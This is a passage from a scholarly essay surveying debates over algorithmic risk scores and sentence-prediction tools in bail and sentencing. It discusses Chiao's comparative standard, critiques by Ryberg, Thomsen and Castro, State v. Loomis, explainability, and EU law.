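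Solove and Matsumi add that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias. The 21 magistrates in Harris County each decided about 1,065 of the 22,361 cases on average, so one prejudiced magistrate would affect about that many, while a biased tool could affect them all. But 21 magistrates each as biased as the tool would do as much harm in total, and one formula is easier to correct than 21 people. Inconsistency reduces the harm mainly when the magistrates are biased in different directions, or when a defendant gets a second chance before someone else.

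The most direct criticism of the comparative standard comes from Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*. They agree that a small improvement on current practice is worth having, but say we cannot know that a change is an improvement without knowing the ideal we are aiming for. They therefore ask whether human or machine judges are better able to make legitimate sentencing decisions. They were answering a later book chapter in which Chiao applied the standard to sentencing, but their point also bears on the 2019 article.

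This is too strong as a general claim. In the invented bail example above, the unconstrained algorithm made fewer mistakes of both kinds than the judges, so we can tell that it is more accurate without knowing what a perfect bail system would look like. The comparison becomes difficult when one method makes more mistakes of one kind and fewer of the other.

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg developed this difficulty in 2024, in a general argument that he does not direct at Chiao. He compares risk assessment to testing for Covid-19. A false positive keeps someone at home for a few days, while a false negative sends an infected person out to infect others, so a less accurate test can be the better one if it makes fewer of the worse mistakes. The same can happen with bail. Imagine that the jail in the example had room for 400 people and a stricter algorithm filled it:

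| | Judges | Stricter algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Detained but would not have reoffended | 210 | 250 |
| Released and reoffended | 110 | 50 |
| Total mistakes | 320 | 300 |
| Total if each needless detention counts double | 530 | 550 |

The algorithm is more accurate, but it is worse if a needless detention is twice as bad as a missed reoffender. Chiao allows for this by suggesting a weighted count of the two kinds of error. Ryberg asks the harder question of where the weights should come from. At sentencing, a false positive can mean a longer prison term, and many theories of punishment set an upper limit for each crime. Whether the extra months exceed that limit depends on how much punishment the crime deserves, which theorists have not worked out in any detail. The problem is worse when an algorithm recommends the sentence itself. If a judge would give eight months and the algorithm recommends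 six, we cannot use follow-up data to determine which is right.

Ryberg concludes that we can't yet say when an algorithm should replace people in either task, except in absurd cases, such as a tool that recommends life imprisonment for everyone. He thinks the problem remains when the algorithm only advises a judge, and when a court evaluates a tool it already uses. His argument is weaker for bail, which is not supposed to be punishment, although somebody still has to decide how bad it is to jail a person needlessly before trial.

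*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026) makes a related criticism of what it calls "Better Decision Arguments", citing Huq and Coglianese among others. These arguments assume that we know what "better" means. A judge who is unsure which principle is right can take that doubt into account, along with what is at stake in the case, whereas the builders of a machine usually have to fix its goal in advance.

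### When people disagree about what a sentence is for

Chiao's best reply comes from a later paper, *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends* (Brennan-Marquez and Chiao 2020), which argues that disagreement about the purpose of a decision is, at least at first sight, a reason to give it to a machine. The paper's case study is sentencing. If some judges sentence mainly to deter and others mainly to give offenders what they deserve, the sentence depends on which judge one gets, which for a defendant who comes to court once is a matter of luck. A machine that combines the different views would make the outcome easier to predict. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao present this predictability as one advantage to weigh against others.

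Theories of punishment disagree about how long a sentence should be, but none makes it depend on which judge hears the case. An algorithm that reduces that dependence and makes nothing else worse is therefore an improvement under any of these theories, even without an agreed ideal sentence to compare it with.

The argument for predictability assumes that nothing else gets worse, which may not hold. Suppose one judge gives four months for a certain crime, another gives twelve, and each hears half the cases. An algorithm that gives everyone eight months keeps the average the same and makes the sentence predictable. But if any sentence over six months is unjust, the judges were treating half of the defendants unjustly, and the algorithm treats all of them unjustly, though less severely than the harsher judge did. Whether the algorithm is better depends on whether the number of people wronged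 matters more than how badly each is wronged, and its predictability doesn't resolve that question.

### A supporter who goes further

There seems to be no published reply devoted to the 2019 article, but it has influenced other work that uses its arguments. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, cites it both for the common objections about bias and transparency and in support of the replies. Chiao mostly discusses tools that inform an official, but Thomsen argues that fully automated sentencing, in which the algorithm's output would ordinarily be the sentence, is permissible in principle.

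Thomsen's answer to the claim that every case is unique resembles Chiao's. A case has endless properties, including the victim's favourite cereal, but a theory of just sentencing specifies which of them matter. Programmers can include those, even if a judge still has to decide whether, for instance, there were mitigating circumstances. Thomsen would write the theory into the program by hand, because a system trained on past sentences would learn the injustices in them.

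When theories disagree, Thomsen suggests weighting each one by how likely it is to be true. If we give three theories probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison, the weighted average is about 101 days. The weighting also partly answers Cox, since it builds doubt about the right goal into the machine. Thomsen admits that this average is too simple, because many theories treat excessive punishment as worse than excessive leniency, and a real model would have to allow for that.

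Yet Thomsen ultimately doubts that we should try. Politicians who win votes by promising harsher punishment would influence the design, and automation would remove the judges who now soften harsh laws. Chiao insists on comparing algorithms with actual judges, not ideal ones. The comparison should then also use the algorithm that governments and companies are likely to build, which may be much worse than the one a philosopher would design.

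## Whether algorithms can be challenged and understood

A badly designed algorithm does less harm if someone can find the fault and get it corrected. A defendant can at least argue with a judge, but a risk score seems more final. Chiao sees the appeal of being able to argue, and adds that airing a grievance can be satisfying even when it changes nothing. Lawyers usually express the worry that scores are hard to challenge in terms of due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty. That procedure can include a hearing, witnesses and cross-examination. On this view, a defendant should be able to contest the data behind a score and the algorithm's design, meaning which facts it uses and how much weight it gives them.

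### Contesting the data and contesting the design

Chiao accepts that accused people have a right to contest the data an algorithm uses, but he finds no traditional right to contest its design. He draws an analogy to a Canadian bail hearing, where the prosecutor relies on what the police report about the allegations and about the accused person's record, community support and any drug or mental health problems. The accused can challenge errors in this information, and Chiao thinks they should also be able to do so when it goes into a risk score.

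But Canadian law doesn't prescribe how a judge should weigh these facts. One judge may care most about missed court dates and another about whether the accused has a job and a home. Nobody regards this as a violation of due process unless a judge's approach is extremely odd. A detained person can ask for a review. The reviewing court looks for legal errors, clearly inappropriate decisions and changed circumstances, but it doesn't tell judges how to think about risk. Chiao concludes that, apart from limits such as the ban on racial discrimination, an accused person has no more right to challenge an algorithm's weights than a judge's.

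The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2016, in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis, charged over a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge, relying partly on a COMPAS score, sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because the method was a trade secret, and that the score described a group rather than him. The court replied that COMPAS used only public records and his own answers, so he could have denied or explained any of the information. It added that the sentence was still individual because the judge was free to disagree with the score.

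The court did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry five warnings:

- The company keeps the method secret.
- The scores rely on group data and cannot identify particular high-risk individuals.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
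- Studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its makers developed it for decisions that the corrections department takes after sentencing.

The case exposes a gap in Chiao's analogy, because a programming mistake can produce a wrong score even when the data about the defendant are correct and the choice of how to weigh them is sound. Loomis could check whether his record listed the right convictions, but not whether the software had calculated the right score from them. Without knowing the weights, a defendant also can't tell which errors in the data are worth contesting.

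The design can matter even when the software works as intended. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that citizens should be able to anticipate which facts the authorities will use to make predictions about them, and to act so that those facts don't apply to them. A secret design makes that difficult, but publishing it would not help people avoid facts they can't control. For example, Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Does predictive sentencing make sense?* that the COMPAS questionnaire asks how old a person was when their parents separated.

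### Why Chiao prefers a regulator

A single algorithm's design may apply to everyone in a state, so it is more like the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which anyone could read and criticise, than like one judge's habits. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, likewise treat seemingly technical choices in criminal justice software as a source of constitutional danger.

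So an algorithm's design needs more scrutiny than one judge's habits, but that doesn't mean defendants should provide it. Suppose a flaw adds an average of one week in jail for each of 5,000 defendants a year. Together they spend about 96 extra years in jail, but each has only about a week to gain from a challenge, which hardly justifies hiring a statistician.

Chiao proposes a specialist regulator with the expertise to check that a tool stays reliable. He argues that lawyers and judges usually can't evaluate statistical tools, and that litigation and plea bargaining are too haphazard to be a good way of keeping such tools accurate. He also thinks a right to contest the results is too weak a requirement. An algorithm is meant to predict much better than a judge does, and if it succeeds, arguing about its technical details in individual cases may add little.

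Justice Shirley Abrahamson's separate opinion in *Loomis* supports Chiao's point about expertise. She agreed with the result, but wrote that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS and "needed all the help it could get". The court had nevertheless refused to let the tool's maker, Northpointe, file a brief. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *State v. Loomis* argues that the five warnings probably won't work either, because they don't tell a judge how much to discount a score. A high score may also lead a judge to give a longer sentence without noticing its influence, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

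Chiao's second reason for wanting a regulator is that private firms develop most of these tools, and he doubts that their incentives lead them to serve the public. The criminal process deals mostly with poor and marginalised people, who have little power in the market. A firm has to satisfy the police department or court that buys its product, not a wrongly detained defendant. Chiao would have governments build the tools themselves or, more realistically, have a regulator monitor how firms design them and how the tools perform in use.

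A regulator can establish that a tool works well in general, but not that it worked properly in Loomis's case. Wisconsin had no such regulator, or even a local validation study. When nobody else examines a tool's design, denying defendants the chance to do so leaves it unchecked. Chiao's position is therefore much stronger as a plan for a reformed system than as a defence of what happened to Loomis. The Harvard comment proposes excluding secret tools or restricting their use until more studies exist.

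### What it means to understand an algorithm

Chiao argues that an algorithm isn't objectionable just because defendants, or even judges, don't understand it, since most people who board an aeroplane or have heart surgery can't explain how the plane or the operation works. He thinks the more plausible requirement is that an expert could understand the algorithm.

Regression models meet this requirement, and Chiao's example is the Arnold Foundation's risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment. In a typical regression, each fact has a fixed weight. If a past missed court date adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds of missing court again, it multiplies those odds by about 1.65 for every defendant. An expert can therefore work out what would change if the record were wrong. A neural network passes the facts through many layers of calculation, so the same missed date might raise one person's score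 sharply and barely affect another's. Experts can measure how often the network is right without being able to explain why. Most courts use simple statistical models, so they largely don't face this problem yet.

Thomsen distinguishes between opacity caused by complexity and opacity caused by lack of access. COMPAS had the second problem, since even a simple formula is opaque to outsiders if the company that owns it keeps it secret. The comparison with aeroplanes works only if independent experts can inspect the algorithm, which is another reason to want a regulator.

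Chiao grants that a reliable network nobody understands is unsettling, but he finds it hard to say what the problem is, if not reliability. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) offers an answer to people who care only about results. It argues that explanations help users work with a system and help others correct it over time. For example, a judge might see a high score and know that the defendant missed a court date because of an emergency operation. The judge should discount the score heavily if the missed date accounts for most of it, but the operation hardly matters if other facts do. Without an explanation, the judge can't tell which is the case and may make a good prediction worse.

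### Do judges' reasons explain their decisions?

Chiao also asks how well we understand judges. A judge can explain why one person got bail and another didn't, but the reasons people give in public are not always their actual reasons. In one set of experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly switched the pictures. Most participants didn't notice and gave sincere reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by John Zerilli and others (2018), similarly argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are.

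The best reply is that people can use a judge's stated reasons to challenge a decision even if those reasons don't describe the judge's actual thinking. Suppose a judge refuses bail because the defendant skipped a hearing, and the defence proves that the court sent the notice to the wrong address. The stated reason then fails, whatever the judge's real motive was, and a higher court can reverse the decision if nothing else supports it. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that institutions demand reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to bias. Slosser and Olsen (2025) also argue in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* that the law needs reasons that justify a decision, not access to anyone's motives.

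Giving a reason also commits the person who gives it. In follow-up experiments, people who had defended the wrong face tended to choose that face later. Similarly, a judge who says that a missed hearing is decisive invites criticism if they ignore one the next day. But software that explains a neural network often fits a second, simpler model that imitates the network's results, and that explanation doesn't constrain what the network does next. A defendant could refute the explanation without challenging whatever produced the score. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen (2026) ask what courts and others should do if such explanations don't work and simpler models can't handle the task.

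This reply weakens Chiao's comparison but doesn't defeat his case for algorithms. It shows that someone must give defendants reasons they can answer. A judge who consults a score can still do that, and *Loomis* requires it. But the judge could write acceptable reasons for a sentence that the score actually determined. Bail decisions are also often quick and poorly documented, so the reasons defendants currently get may not give them much to answer.

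Others value reasons and explanations for more than helping to correct mistakes. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, complains that writers on AI judges concentrate on whether the outcomes follow the law and neglect the process, including whether anyone answers for the decision. Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that machine learning would weaken public administration even if it were unbiased and easy to understand, because officials rely on discussion with each other and on practical knowledge that they can't fully put into words. This argument concerns government agencies and applies less well to a judge who decides bail alone in a few minutes. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than human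 decision-makers.

Chiao has returned to these questions several times. In a 2022 chapter, he asked whether human judges are more transparent at sentencing than algorithms. In the same volume, Jesper Ryberg's *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* observes that people often complain about opacity but rarely explain what is wrong with it, and looks for an answer in the traditional reasons for making judges explain themselves. The University of Toronto lists a 2023 article by Chiao and Martin Heslop on explainability and the "epistemic division of labour" in adjudication, or how people depend on one another's knowledge when a court decides a case. Chiao's *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, also from 2023, connects unease about algorithms with an older debate over whether statistics alone can ever justify a verdict.

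### The European right to an explanation

In 2019 Chiao noted that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) included a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, but said it remained to be seen what this involved. Metikoš and van Domselaar report in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) that the EU's Court of Justice has since recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works, in the 2025 case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court said the right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision.

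That right barely applies in criminal courts. It would cover a decision made entirely by an algorithm, but not one made by a judge who consults an algorithm's score. The GDPR also excludes data that authorities process to investigate, prosecute or punish crimes. A separate EU directive covers that data.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, Article 86 covers systems that help judges research and interpret the facts or the law, and entitles the person affected to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. They mention a Dutch pilot in which a language model already helps judges write criminal verdicts. The Act leaves open whether the explanation must cover how the system works in general or how it reached a particular result. General information would help someone criticise the design, but a defendant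 who suspects a mistake in the data needs to know what happened in their own case.

### Punishment as communication

The philosopher Antony Duff holds that punishment should communicate censure for a public wrong, in the hope that the offender will understand and accept it. If he is right, using a machine for part of sentencing could seem to defeat that purpose.

Chiao has three replies. First, he points out that police work and bail come before any finding of guilt, so they are not occasions for censure. Second, even if an algorithm that predicts reoffending does nothing to communicate censure, it need not interfere with that communication. Duff himself allows the criminal law some forward-looking aims, such as deterrence. Third, instead of predicting reoffending, an algorithm could predict what sentence a typical judge would consider proportionate.

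Castro and colleagues object to giving people longer sentences because they are likely to reoffend, a use of prediction that the second reply seems to leave open. They describe Paul Zilly, who stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw a very high risk score and imposed two years in state prison. On a theory like Duff's, it is hard to say what the state is censuring with the second year. The chance that Zilly might steal again did not make his theft any worse, and if the state may censure a disposition to steal, it could also punish people who never act on theirs.

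Castro and colleagues argue that other theories of punishment don't support the practice either. If offenders should get what they deserve, their sentences should depend on how serious the crime was and how much they were to blame. An offender whose score is based partly on a troubled childhood may even be less to blame. If punishment should reduce crime, longer sentences seem a poor method. They cite an estimate that California's three-strikes law prevented about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of $4.6 billion, or roughly $148,000 per crime. Another estimate is that spending the same money on police would have prevented about a million crimes.

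The argument from crime reduction is the weaker of the two, because average effects can't rule out a benefit from detaining a small group at very high risk. Castro and colleagues add that such detention would be crime control, not punishment, which leaves open whether the state may detain people for that purpose. Their conclusion means that a more accurate prediction is not by itself a reason for a longer sentence. It doesn't affect bail, and they favour using risk scores to decide who should get services such as therapy.

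### Predicting the proportionate sentence

In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), Chiao had already worked out the idea behind his third reply. Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, explains how it would work. A court system records the relevant facts and the sentence in each of a large number of past cases. A judge with a new case enters its facts, and the algorithm predicts the sentence that judges there would usually give. The judge may depart from the prediction, especially in an unusual case, and must give reasons, to avoid rubber-stamping. The new sentence then goes into the data.

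Chiao expects sentences for similar crimes to move closer to the average. He thinks this could make the message of punishment clearer, since a sentence would depend less on arbitrary differences between judges. The judge would still deliver the censure and explain it.

Ryberg objects that moving closer to the average is not clearly an improvement if the average is too harsh. Suppose a certain burglary deserves six months, and five judges would sentence it as follows:

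| | Without the algorithm | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Judge 2 | 9 months | 11 months |
| Judge 3 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Judge 4 | 15 months | 13 months |
| Judge 5 | 18 months | 14 months |
| Average | 12 months | 12 months |
| Average excess | 6 months | 6 months |

The algorithm helps the offenders who would have faced the two harshest judges, but it harms those who would have faced the two most lenient. The total excess stays the same, and the one offender who would have received the right sentence no longer does. The example is plausible because many proportionality theorists think that current sentences are much too long. Andreas von Hirsch, one of the most influential, has held that even the most serious crimes should seldom lead to more than five years in prison.

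Ryberg's conclusion depends on how the wrong of excessive punishment increases with the excess. If each extra month is worse than the one before, cutting an 18-month sentence to 14 months does more good than raising a 6-month sentence to 10 months does harm. If the wrong is measured by the square of the excess, for example, the total in the table falls from 270 to 190. Ryberg mentions this possibility but says he knows of nobody who has defended it. Thomsen, however, reports that many theories of just sentencing treat the wrong as growing faster than the excess. If those theories are right, reducing the spread of sentences can be an improvement even when the average sentence is too harsh.

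Ryberg argues that even if equal treatment matters in itself, it can't be all that matters, since twenty years for a minor theft would not become acceptable if every thief got the same. We would have to weigh equality against what each offender deserves, and he knows of no theory of how to do this.

Ryberg presents a dilemma. An algorithm trained on actual sentences will reproduce their severity, while one trained on ideal sentences would recommend punishments so different from current ones that no legal system would adopt it. A legislature might avoid both problems by keeping the data on actual sentences but setting the software to recommend slightly less than the average, then lowering the figure again every few years. Politicians might refuse, but a gradual reduction would avoid the sudden break with existing practice that Ryberg considers unrealistic.
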